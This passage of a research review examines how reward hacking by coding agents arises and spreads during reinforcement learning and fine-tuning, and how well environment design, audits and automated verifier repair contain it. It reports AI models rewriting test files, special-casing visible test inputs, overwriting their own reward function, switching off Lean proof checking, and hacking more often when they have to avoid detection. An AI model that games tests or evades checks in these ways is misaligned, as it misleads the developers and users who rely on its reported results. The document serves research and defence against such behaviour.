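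The agent trained with the stronger tests scored 59.1 after 200 training steps, while the one trained with the original tests never scored above 55.5 in 350 steps. The agent trained with the original tests appeared to master more of its training tasks but did worse in evaluation, so it hadn't really mastered some of them. The 3.6-point gap would be weak evidence on its own, because Slinko and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same agent can differ by more. But the agent trained with the stronger tests also led at every step where the team compared the two, which is better evidence, although successive scores from the same training run aren't independent.

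The choice of tasks may explain much of why this result differs from Zhang's. Every task in the *Arctic-SWE* comparison had tests that a wrong patch had already passed, whereas Zhang found leaks in only 31% of the training tasks. *Arctic-SWE* is therefore better evidence of how much weak tests can harm coding agents, but it probably overstates the average harm across an ordinary mix of tasks. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites an anonymous study in which making half of the training verifiers too permissive cut true capability by 7 points. That share of faulty verifiers is also much higher than in Zhang's experiment.

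The training method could matter too. The studies by Zhang, by Plesner and colleagues, and by Egashira and colleagues all used GRPO or close relatives of it. Even a weak test suite catches many wrong programs. GRPO makes the model less likely to write programs like those, while RFT only leaves them out of the training data.

*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) offers some direct evidence about rejection sampling. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on different sets of 5,000 solutions to programming problems, using a stronger set of generated tests to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Training on solutions that passed the stronger tests raised the share of new problems the model solved at least once in five or ten attempts. Training on solutions that failed them lowered the model's scores more. In the team's reinforcement learning experiment, training with the original tests lowered the model's overall performance,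 while training with the stronger tests raised it.

But correctness can't be the only thing that mattered in the fine-tuning experiment. Training on randomly chosen solutions lowered single-try success even more than training on wrong ones, although the random set presumably contained more correct programs. Using the stronger tests to remove wrong solutions reduced the damage, but single-try success still fell somewhat.

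## Whether a small share of exploits grows into a habit

Deliberate exploits can spread more easily than honest mistakes, because one trick may work on many tasks. In one experiment, an exploit appeared in about one training example in 80, and reinforcement learning made it some models' usual behaviour. Other models never picked up the habit from the same data. Removing every exploit from the data prevented the problem in that experiment. In another, some models used exploits more often even after training only on honest solutions, probably because they also learned from the reasoning that led to those solutions.

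### A trick that works on every task

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment where they could count exploits exactly. The model plays a number game in which it must reach a target using each given number once. Given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, it could write 3 × 5 + 7. It receives one file for its expression and another containing the test, and returns edited versions of both. It can therefore pass without solving the puzzle by rewriting the test to accept anything or by changing the target to a number it can reach. A separate check against the original puzzle, not used in training, shows whether the model solved it.

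The team collected about 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it sometimes cheated without being asked to, and about 1.2% of the accepted attempts, or roughly 187, were hacks. The team fine-tuned smaller models on the accepted attempts, then trained them with GRPO on 4,000 new puzzles, rewarding them for passing the test and following the required format. For comparison, the team also trained the original models with GRPO alone.

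| Model | Hacking after GRPO alone | Hacking after fine-tuning on the o4-mini data, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Not learned | 80–90% at its peak in training |
| Qwen3-8B | Not learned | 80–90% at its peak in training |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Not learned | Under 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | Not learned | Under 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Not learned | Not sustained |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not learned | Near zero |
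| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | About 60% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Learned | – |

Reinforcement learning amplified the hacking. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked, as expected from imitating data that was 98.8% honest. Those that went on to hack started within the first 100 steps of GRPO. In a final test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose the most likely next word, and 85.0% of the time when it sampled more randomly.

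For this model, the growth in hacking still depended on the hacks in the fine-tuning data. When Khalifa and colleagues removed them and repeated the GRPO training, hacking stayed near zero and the model learned to solve about 78% of the puzzles honestly, its best result under any condition.

The earlier arithmetic for approaches that carry over between tasks helps explain this. Rewriting the test works on every puzzle, while honest attempts often fail. If honest attempts passed half the time, each round of filtering would double the ratio of hacks to honest attempts, and hacks that began at 1.2% would outnumber honest attempts after seven rounds. GRPO doesn't filter in rounds, but it also favours whatever passes more often.

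The same reasoning explains why GRPO alone had little effect on most models. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen an exploit that the model tries. In 100,000 attempts, a model that cheats 0.001% of the time will probably cheat about once, while one that cheats 1.2% of the time will cheat about 1,200 times.

As Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B began to cheat, they also solved fewer puzzles honestly. They stopped attempting honest solutions to some puzzles they had been able to solve, so cheating took the place of skill they already had.

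The fine-tuning data also influenced how the models cheated. Nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacks rewrote the test, one of the methods o4-mini had used. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which discovered hacking during GRPO without seeing any examples, always changed the target instead.

### How much the share matters

In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 attempts, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. They then trained the models with the same reinforcement learning. Since every set was the same size, differences between the results should come from the share of hacks.

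| Model | Hack rate reached with 5% hacks | With 10% or 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | About 80% | About 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | About 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | About 19% | 45–52% |

Models trained on a larger share of hacks began hacking sooner. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share affected only how quickly hacking became dominant, while the two Qwen models also ended up hacking less in the 5% condition. The 20% sets required 400 hacks, more than twice as many as the original data contained, so the team must have repeated some or obtained others.

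The share of hacks seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20% of the time after training on about 187 hacks among 15,599 attempts, but about 80% of the time after training on 100 hacks among 2,000. The larger set also gave it far more practice at solving puzzles without hacking, which may have helped keep the rate low. Khalifa and colleagues contrast their result with that of Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that a roughly fixed number of malicious examples could corrupt a model regardless of dataset size.

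Training first on data with few hacks may even make a model less likely to learn to hack. Qwen2.5-3B hacked about 60% of the time after GRPO alone, but about 19% of the time when it was trained on data with 5% hacks before GRPO. The comparison is rough because the first figure comes from a final test and the second from the training curve.

Given the error rates in the coding collections described earlier, a 1.2% share of exploits is plausible in real training data. But rewriting the test works on every task here, and few exploits in those collections are likely to work that widely.

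The first hacks in this experiment came from a stronger model, so the fine-tuning step was distillation. But two of the eight models discovered hacking by themselves during GRPO. This is direct evidence that self-training can create the habit, at least when the model can edit the test.

### Hacking on other tasks

A model that learns to rewrite one test file has a narrow habit. The problem would be more serious if the model also learned to cheat in other ways on other tasks.

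Khalifa and colleagues checked this on HumanEval's short Python problems. They showed each model up to three tests, hid the rest, and had another model, GPT-5-nano, flag solutions written to exploit the visible tests. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the flagged share rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after GRPO.

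Most of these models had learned to override a test, but here they wrote special cases for the visible test inputs. One function that should have returned the sum of squares instead checked for the two lists in the tests, returned the expected total for each, and returned 0 for everything else. The models therefore seem to have learned a broader tendency to aim at passing tests rather than solving the problem. On harder problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, the final rates were only 10% to 14%.

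These percentages are somewhat uncertain, since GPT-5-nano agreed with human labels on 75% to 96% of the HumanEval solutions, depending on the model. The flagged share could also rise if a model got worse at honest programming, because fewer of its honest solutions would pass the visible tests. The new tasks also looked much like the training tasks, because the HumanEval prompt used the same two-file format and told the model that only the test result counted.

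An earlier study, *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues, 2024), used expert iteration, the training method closest to the one in the claim. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on four sets of multiple-choice tasks with flawed scoring, some of which rewarded the model for agreeing with the user's stated opinion. In each of 15 rounds, the model gave five answers to each of 100 prompts per set, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.

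After training, the model hacked an average of 2.6 times as often on four other sets of tasks with different opportunities to cheat. The increases ranged from 1 percentage point for an email assistant to 19 points for choosing between pieces of code, so some were small despite the large multiple. In its reasoning, the model also wrote more often about what the user believed and how someone would evaluate the answer. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that this reasoning led it to hack on new tasks.

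This is good evidence that repeated self-training can spread hacking, but it doesn't test a small share of exploits. Every prompt in the expert-iteration runs offered a way to cheat, and the model could cheat just by picking the right option. The researchers had also first fine-tuned the model to be more compliant, including on a few dozen harmful requests.

Some of the increase may come from fine-tuning in general. In a separate experiment with ready-made examples, even training on honest answers raised hacking in most settings. But training on hacks led to 1.3 to 2.0 times as much hacking as in the best-performing comparison model, so the content of the examples mattered too.

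A later experiment tested whether minor hacks lead to more harmful ones. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 750 scenarios in which it could gain reward by doing minor harm. A model wrote the example responses, which showed hacking wherever it earned the most reward. On new scenarios where hacking caused serious harm, GPT-4.1's rate of successful hacking rose from 28% to 78%. In one such scenario, an agent piloting a drone earned a point for every hot spot it found after a fire, and could earn more by starting fires and deleting the evidence from its log.

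GPT-4.1's hacking rate in scenarios where it had to avoid detection rose from 23% to 50% even when the training scenarios included no oversight. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini showed almost no change in that test. The experiment also provides little evidence about rare exploits, because the examples taught hacking openly and the prompts explained exactly how the reward worked. All the scenarios came from the same generator and had a similar structure, which probably helped the habit carry over.

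### Models that did not pick up the habit

The results in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* are more favourable to the claim. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The easiest only required putting a particular string in a comment, while harder ones required changing the inputs the verifier used to calculate the right answer. The problem descriptions contained hints, so a model could in principle work out each exploit.

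The group used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3 models on these problems, mainly the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions. They varied the settings, the mix of exploits and the number of turns, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, apparent hacks rose slowly, but many were honest attempts with bugs that the weak tests missed, so the rise overstated deliberate hacking.

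EleutherAI then fine-tuned models directly on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of them. When it didn't, GPT-OSS hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen in under 5%. The two models were about equally able to find new exploits, but GPT-OSS used them more readily without being asked.

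This result agrees with Khalifa and colleagues' findings wherever the two experiments overlap, even though they found a hacking rate of 80–90% in Qwen3-8B. Neither experiment produced much hacking in Qwen 3 models through reinforcement learning alone. Fine-tuning on hacks also had little effect on these models' behavior in unfamiliar tasks, with hacking rates of 3% on HumanEval and under 5% on the unseen exploits.

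The high rate appeared only when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning, on the same kind of puzzle and with the same trick available every time. EleutherAI didn't report trying that combination. Reinforcement learning would also have had less to reinforce in EleutherAI's 26 exploits, because a trick that worked against one verifier often failed against the next.

Reinforcement learning brings out hacking more readily in some other models. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that an experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute produced consistent hacking in GPT-OSS and Olmo-3 models on programming contest problems. This fits the difference between model families that EleutherAI found, though on the number puzzles one Qwen 2.5 model became among the worst hackers and Llama-3.1-8B the most resistant. A developer would have to test the particular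 model, since neither size nor family reliably predicts how readily it will learn to hack.

The third premise, that wrong attempts stay scattered and don't become a habit, therefore holds for some models but fails badly for others. It looks safest where exploits are rare and each works on only a few tasks. The collapse on the number puzzles came from common exploits that each worked on many tasks. How often real environments have such exploits is a separate question.

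Khalifa and colleagues also tried to stop the collapse during GRPO. Telling Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to modify the test reduced hacking, but honest success settled near 40%, or fell to zero with a stricter warning. Reducing the reward for hacks worked better. Honest success recovered, and hacking on HumanEval fell from 38% to as low as 15%. In this environment, a developer can apply this penalty without knowing the right answer, because every hack changes part of a file that the model should have left alone.

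### Honest solutions with suspicious reasoning

In the results so far, the habit grew from exploits that the filter let through. A 2025 experiment tested whether hacking could increase even if the filter removed every exploit.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini short programming problems with test cases, one of which was deliberately wrong. In one problem, the program had to return the smallest of three numbers, but one test listed 20 as the right answer for 10, 20 and 0. A correct program fails that test, so the model can pass all the tests only by writing a special case for the wrong one.

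They then added a prompt telling the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases, and the model hacked in 28% of attempts. For the training data, the researchers sampled ten attempts at each problem, selected honest ones, and used another model to remove any remaining hacks. They then checked the data by hand and removed two or three hacks that the second model had missed, which left 146 honest solutions.

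This filter was much stricter than an ordinary verifier, which would have run the tests, kept the programs that special-cased them and rejected the honest ones. The experiment therefore shows what can happen with a nearly perfect outcome filter.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the 146 solutions twice, once with the prompt that encouraged hacking and once with that prompt deleted. The model's responses, including their reasoning, were the same in both training sets. The researchers then tested both versions on new problems from the same source.

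The model trained with the prompt hacked less than before, as you would expect after training on honest solutions, but the model trained without the prompt hacked more. The researchers note that the second model hacked nearly as often as a model trained entirely on hacks with the encouraging prompt kept in. One reader objected that this comparison may exaggerate the effect, because keeping the prompt could teach a model to hack only when told to.

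Training on the same 146 solutions with the prompt deleted raised hacking in GPT-4o, but hacking fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates. In every model, though, the version trained without the prompt hacked more than the version trained with it.

A plausible explanation is that the training had two opposing effects. The honest final programs taught the models not to hack, while the reasoning before them taught the models to think about passing the tests. A model that already hacked often had more to learn from the honest programs, whereas the reasoning could have the larger effect on a model that seldom hacked.

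The model's reasoning often focused on the tests. In half of the responses it mentioned the test cases, in 32% it said it intended to pass them, and in 20% it noticed that one was wrong. In one response, the task was to find the largest of three numbers, but a test wrongly expected the first. The model wrote that it would return the first number in certain cases to satisfy the tests, but then wrote a program that correctly returned the largest.

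Some readers argued that the result was less surprising than it sounded, since training would be expected to encourage hacking if many of the examples show a model planning to satisfy bad tests. When asked for a random sample, the researchers drew ten responses and judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent, which suggests that suspicious reasoning was common but absent from most examples.

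Another objection was that the filter might favour problems where hacking is difficult. The model could then learn from examples in which it considered cheating and held back only because it had no easy way to cheat. The researchers replied that when they sampled ten attempts, they often got an honest solution even to problems that invited hacking. This reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, since they may have found no honest solution to some problems.

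Hidden hacks are a less likely explanation because the researchers had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version. In that version, the model picked one of two programs, and nobody needed to judge whether its choice was a hack.

The most useful test not yet run is to train on the final programs without the reasoning. If hacking no longer rose, the reasoning almost certainly caused the original increase. The researchers agreed this test would be valuable. Until someone runs it, the evidence for the role of reasoning is indirect. In addition, 146 examples of one kind of task are a narrow basis for any general rule. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack.

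### When the visible text gives nothing away

Removing suspicious reasoning as well might not be enough. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied a tendency to delete things, which isn't reward hacking but raises the same problem for filters. They trained a teacher model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to prefer deleting files and accounts. They then had it plan harmless tasks, such as writing reports, and discarded every plan that contained one of many deletion-related words or named a destructive tool.

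They fine-tuned fresh copies of the same base model, the students, on the remaining plans, which averaged 145 per run. In a simulated environment where the agents' actions took effect, these students permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the base model. A control student, whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible actions, caused permanent damage in 11.2% of episodes. Fine-tuning on this style of plan may therefore explain a small part of the increase, but not most of it.

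The plans contained no obvious sign of the tendency. Another model reviewed the filtered plans from all three runs and removed only one of 1,200, and the tendency didn't weaken. The actions in the remaining plans were also milder than those in the control data, so a student that copied them should have become more cautious. Dang and colleagues couldn't identify what carried the tendency over. One possibility is the filter, which discarded 39% to 84% of the biased teacher's plans and so changed which tasks remained.

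The size of the effect is uncertain, because the three training runs gave rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% in a simpler test of the students' first action. The researchers had also deliberately trained a strong preference into the teacher. When they trained a teacher to prefer deletion only after a trigger phrase, its students didn't inherit the behaviour. A model that bends rules only because of a prompt may be more like that second teacher, so this experiment is weaker evidence about prompts than the one with the 146 solutions.

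### Behaviour that comes from the scaffold

An agent's scaffold can have the same effect as the prompt in the GPT-4o-mini experiment. Suppose it tells the agent fixing the page-count bug not to submit until every test passes. The agent opens the test file, sees that 21 results should give 3 pages, and considers returning 3 whenever the input is 21. It then notices that rounding up is just as easy and does that instead.

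The final patch is correct, so even a perfect outcome filter keeps the attempt. Fine-tuning then makes every step in it more likely, including searching for the test file and considering a special case. If the developer has removed the scaffold's instruction from the training example, the model learns to take these steps under an ordinary prompt. On a bug that is harder to fix properly, it may actually write the special case.

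Unlike the effect of STaR's hints, hacking in the 2025 experiment outlasted the prompt that produced it in some models, even though every final result in the training data was honest. But the experiment covered only one round of training. With an ordinary test suite, some of the additional hacks would pass in the next round and become training data. Further rounds of honest solutions might instead bring hacking back down if the filter were perfect.

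Scaffolds can also produce more exploits for an ordinary filter to accept. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), GPT-4o-mini made several attempts at a task in one conversation, reflecting on the results between attempts. Expert iteration on the high-scoring attempts led the model, in rare cases, to overwrite its own reward function on a later task. Standard expert iteration with the same output budget never did. But the paper covers only three runs of each method, and two of the standard runs stopped early because the model hadn't learned to cheat on an easier task.

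Keeping the original instructions in the training examples seems to reduce the risk. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, hacking fell when the prompt encouraging it was kept. Khalifa and colleagues found something similar when they told two Qwen models during GRPO that they could override the test. The models did so almost every time, but nearly stopped once the instruction was removed. They had apparently learned to hack when told they could, rather than as a general habit. However, for the one model with published results, this training also held back honest problem-solving at first.

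Developers who train an agent on the same instructions it had while making the attempts therefore take less risk than those who shorten or replace the instructions afterwards. If they do change the instructions, they need to read the reasoning in the accepted attempts as well as checking the final results. They also need to test the trained model on tasks where cheating is possible and nothing in the prompt encourages it.

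## Exploit rates when the environment is well designed

Training on successful attempts can reinforce an exploit only if the environment counts it as a success. When developers close the obvious loopholes before training, confirmed exploits can be rare. In one very large training run, they made up less than 2% of attempts. Models that are told to cheat find exploits much more often, and on some benchmarks they can still exploit a fifth or more of the tasks.

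### What counts as well designed

The definition of "well designed" has to rest on features that a developer can check before training starts. If it only meant that nobody had hacked the environment yet, the claim's fourth premise could never be proved wrong, because anyone could blame every hack on bad design.

| Feature | What the developer checks | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | The agent can't read or edit the tests that grade it | Answers copied from the tests, rewritten tests |
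| No leaked solution | The fix isn't in later commits, caches or build logs, and the agent can't download it | Copying the fix |
| Isolated grading | Grading runs in a separate place that receives only the files the task asks for | Tampering with the grader |
| Checks against a reference | The reference solution passes, the original code fails, and known wrong solutions fail | Gaps in the tests that someone has already found |

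An environment can have the first three features and still accept wrong work. Even if the only new test for the page-count bug is hidden, an agent could guess from the user's report that the test uses 21 results, and a special case for 21 would pass.

Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, built 32 coding tasks with isolated grading, clean workspaces and tests that the model couldn't edit, but only two or three test cases each. During 60 steps of GRPO, the hacking rate was 22.3%. When an automated repair agent added test cases during training, the rate fell to 2.1%. They counted any wrong solution that passed the tests as a hack, so some of the counted hacks were probably honest mistakes.

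### Tasks that can be hacked

The share of tasks that an attacker can hack suggests how often a model could come to use exploits, which may be much more often than it does now. If 20% of tasks are hackable and a model uses an exploit in 2% of its attempts at those tasks, only 0.4% of all its attempts use one. If training then taught it to use an exploit in every attempt at a hackable task, the figure would rise to 20%.

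Rajan measured the first rate by having Claude models attack several benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the attacker saw the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, and proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the reference on at least one input. The rule was stricter for newer benchmarks, where a hack had to fail an extra test or an improved grader that the reference passed.

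| Benchmark | Attacker | Hackable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 of 49 (22.4%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% of 49, averaged over three runs |
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 23 of 100 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9 of 112 (8.0%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 of 62 (3.2%) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 of 67 (1.5%) |

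The stronger attacker hacked more than twice as many of the same SWE-bench Verified tasks, so a hackability rate is hard to interpret without knowing which attacker was used. Both SWE-bench Verified figures include patches that may be acceptable alternatives to the reference. If a task counts only when the patch behaves differently from the reference on an input that the issue describes, the rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8%.

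Sonnet 5.5 hacked 57.8% of the tasks when Rajan showed it part of the reference solution and 32.0% when Rajan withheld it. The second condition is closer to training, where a model doesn't normally see any of the solution. In the runs without it, 28 of the 91 passing patches Sonnet 5.5 offered as exploits were the reference fix. This favours the claim, because the shortest patch that passes is often the right one for a small bug. But Sonnet 5.5 may also have remembered some of these fixes from its training data.

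Engineers had spent 404 hours cleaning up SWE-bench Pro V2, repairing or retiring 480 of the original 731 tasks, but the attacker still hacked 23 of the 100 tasks that Rajan sampled. Another 35 had a passing patch that Rajan could not classify as right or wrong. One of the confirmed hacks stored the answers to the tested queries.

Hiding the tests seems to help. On the two Terminal-Bench releases, the attacker succeeded only after reading the verifier, but it made just one or two attempts per task in each setting. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models try to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five terminal benchmarks without seeing the verifiers' code. The models hacked 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 in the older Terminal-Bench 2.0. The lower rate on the 4.1 release could come from better tasks,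 a weaker attack or both.

### Science graders and formal proofs

Terminal-Bench-Science grades results such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. Besides the brief attacks in the table, Rajan gave an agent up to an hour on each task to work out how the grader behaved and try at least three kinds of attack. The agent could not read the tests or tamper with the grading, and it passed none of the 61 tasks it finished. With a sample of that size, the true success rate could still be nearly 5%.

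Rajan also corrupted the reference results, for example by scaling them or adding noise, and ran 780 corrupted versions through the real graders. Five of the 40 graders accepted at least one clearly wrong result. None of the attacks had exposed these gaps, so a benchmark that resists attack can still reward unintentional mistakes.

Formal theorem proving comes closest to having a sound verifier. The model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. The kernel rejects the gaps in rigour that were common among the correct olympiad answers described earlier. Both the exploit rate e and the false-positive rate f in the earlier formulas are close to zero, so nearly every attempt that expert iteration trains on is a valid proof.

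Formal proof checking still leaves two openings for exploits. A person or model has to translate the theorem into the formal language, and a prover can give a valid proof of a mistranslated statement. The software around the kernel can also fail. In one of the two hacks on Terminal-Bench 4.1, the attacker got a Lean proof accepted by switching off part of the checking from inside its submission. Rechecking finished proofs in a separate process that the submission can't configure should prevent this.

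A sound checker makes gains easier to interpret, since a higher score on new theorems can't come from false positives. It doesn't guarantee gains, though. Chaudhry's number puzzles also had an exact check, but a single round of RFT on them built little skill.

### What models submit when nobody asks them to cheat

Public leaderboards show how often models use the exploits that attackers find. Rajan ran 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches from five leading models alongside the reference solutions, and 542 (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the task. Two models independently judged the differences and agreed that 47 patches were wrong. In a stricter review, a model confirmed that 12 of the 47 were wrong, judged 20 harmless and left 15 undecided.

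The 12 confirmed patches are 0.9% of the total. Adding the unsure cases gives 2.0%, and counting all 47 gives 3.5%. TestJack, the auditing method of Yao and colleagues, refuted 43.5% of the passing DeepSWE attempts it examined.

TestJack needs only one failed test to refute a patch, and that test can check a requirement that the task description implies but doesn't state. Rajan's rule covers only stated requirements and needs much more agreement. In Rajan's audit, 40% of patches differed, close to TestJack's 43.5%. The two audits covered different attempts, so this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that they may find differences at similar rates and disagree mainly about which ones matter. On a long task with dozens of requirements, a patch that mishandles one obscure case fails TestJack's standard, while a reviewer under Rajan's rule might call the difference harmless.

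TestJack's standard suits a buyer who wants to know whether the work is complete. Both figures are only indirect evidence about exploits, since a patch can also be wrong through carelessness. TestJack's 43.5% includes every overlooked requirement, so deliberate exploits are probably a small part of it.

The wrong patches that Rajan confirmed came from only eight tasks. Across all models on the leaderboard, new tests for those tasks rejected 31 of the 437 passing patches. On the older Terminal-Bench 2, Rajan found 4 wrong passes among 142, mostly on tasks chosen because their tests checked little.

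Weak tests may also raise leaderboard scores a little. Across 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, the pass rate on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack was 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks of the same rated difficulty. Most of that gap arises because an attacker can hack only tasks it is able to pass, and those tend to be easier for other models too. When Rajan pooled three attacks and compared the hackable tasks with random sets of passable ones, a modest difference remained (p = 0.014).

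On DeepSWE, the attacker hacked 8.0% of the tasks, while only 0.9% of the submitted passes were wrong under the strict rule. That is encouraging, but these models had already finished training. Training that rewards every pass also rewards exploits, so it can lead a model to find openings it would otherwise ignore.

### Rates during training

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the shortcuts that coding agents took before the team added its defences. Agents read the project's version history at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%, edited test files at 2.4% to 19.4%, and downloaded the reference fix at 1.9%. The paper doesn't explain the ranges or give the denominators, so readers can't tell whether 20.5% refers to all attempts or to one unusual group.

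These rates also overstate cheating, because good developers read a project's history to understand the code and add a test for each bug they fix. These actions are exploits only if the agent copies the fix from a later commit or changes a test to make bad code pass.

The defences correspond to the first three features in the definition. Du and colleagues reduced the visible history to a single commit, blocked downloads with a firewall that the agent couldn't change, and withheld the tests until grading. They also removed tasks whose grader applied the reference solution itself, because those tasks would have rewarded any attempt. About 2.5% of the tasks they inspected had this fault.

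With the defences in place, they trained a 35-billion-parameter model under three scaffolds, using a method related to GRPO. Its scores on SWE-bench Verified, which shared no repositories with the training tasks, rose from 64.0% to 70.4%, from 62.4% to 68.2% and from 57.2% to 66.6%. Each gain comes from a single run and is measured at that run's best checkpoint, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. In the first run, the share of benchmark tasks on which the agent edited the wrong file also fell from 6.4% to 3.0%. The agent seems to have got better at finding bugs, because a trick for passing tests wouldn't help it find the right file.

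Xiaomi's report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a more thorough task screening for models with 310 billion and about a trillion parameters. If a coding task had a reference solution, the tests of new behaviour had to fail without that solution, pass with it, and give the same results in eight reruns. A coding agent attempted each coding task four times, and an auditing agent judged the solutions and looked for cases where it disagreed with the verifier. The team also deleted later commits, build logs and caches that might contain the solution, and cut the agents off from the network.

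A separate agent then tried to hack the environments. It found many exploits that the team hadn't seen in training and that the clean-up had missed. The team kept fixing these and rerunning the agent until it found none in any environment. During the final training run, confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of trajectories for both models.

That low figure isn't due to environment design alone. During training, a grading model compared the attempts and set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero, which reduced the incentive to repeat them. The grader confirmed a hack when it had evidence that the agent relied on an outside or leaked answer, so the count may leave out code fitted to the tests. Each training step contained about 25,000 trajectories, so even a 2% rate would mean about 500 hacks per step.

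The report also found that, in runs without the grading model, the models increasingly hid errors, loosened validation and added speculative code that might satisfy a test. These changes aren't necessarily exploits, but they make a pass more likely without improving the software. In runs with the grading model, the models tended to write smaller and more precise patches.

Even so, much of what the models learned carried over to scaffolds they hadn't trained with. When Xiaomi trained with several scaffolds, the average DeepSWE score under three others rose from about 50% to 66%. Rajan's attacker hacked only 8.0% of DeepSWE's tasks, so exploits probably don't account for the whole rise.

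The clearest comparison comes from a much smaller model. In *Steering RL Training*, researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on LeetCode problems, once with a loophole and once without. The loophole let the model replace the function that ran the tests. The prompt named the function but didn't say the model could replace it.

Before training, the model exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of attempts, which is about once every four training steps at 256 attempts per step. This was enough for the model to discover the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps in every run that included it. After 200 steps, models trained with the loophole exploited it in about 79% of attempts on a separate evaluation, compared with about 0% for models trained without it.

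The model, problems and training method were the same for both groups, so the environment caused the difference. The experiment counted only this exploit, so the second group may have cheated in other ways. The experiment also used a loophole that worked on every problem, which is the worst case described earlier.

The researchers then left the loophole open and used a perfect detector to drop every successful hack from the training updates. The final hacking rate was 0.9%, slightly higher than after training without the loophole. The detector had kept attempts that replaced the test function but also solved the problem, and these became more common. Closing the loophole removes the reason to cheat, but filtering out the hacks left some tendency to cheat, as in the GPT-4o-mini experiment.

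### How far automated repair can go

Nobody can inspect tens of thousands of environments by hand, so Zeng and colleagues automated the inspection and repair. They first move grading into a separate sandbox and copy only the task's expected outputs there. One agent, which can read the verifier, then looks for an exploit, and another repairs the weakness it found. A repair takes effect only if a reviewer confirms that it hasn't changed the task or weakened the tests, earlier honest solutions still pass, and a fresh agent can solve the task. The process then repeats on the repaired version.

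GPT-5.6 Luna did the repairs for 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and stronger models acted as attackers. The table gives the share of Claude Opus 5's attacks that succeeded and its success rate when it tried to solve the tasks honestly.

| State of the tasks | Told to cheat | Given known exploits | Shown the verifier | Honest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separate grading only | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
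| After repeated repair | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Separate grading accounts for more than half of the fall in the exploit rate from 69.9% to 12.1%, and it did not reduce honest success. It did little against an attacker who could read the verifier. Repeated repair also lowered that attacker's exploit rate, but only to 63.1%. These environments therefore depend heavily on keeping the verifier's code secret.

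All these attackers had instructions to cheat, so an ordinary model would probably exploit the repaired tasks in fewer than 12.1% of attempts. But a model in reinforcement learning receives a score after each of thousands of attempts, so even if it can't see the verifier, it can gradually learn what the verifier accepts. Over a long training run, its success rate at cheating could move from the first column towards the third.

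Repeating the search and repair worked better than making one large repair. When Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks per task and repaired everything at once, 24.5% of Opus 5's later attacks succeeded, twice the rate after repeated repair. Without the three checks, a single repair lowered the attack success rate to 18.6%, but the success rate of honest attempts fell to 83.0% because some repairs caused good work to be rejected.

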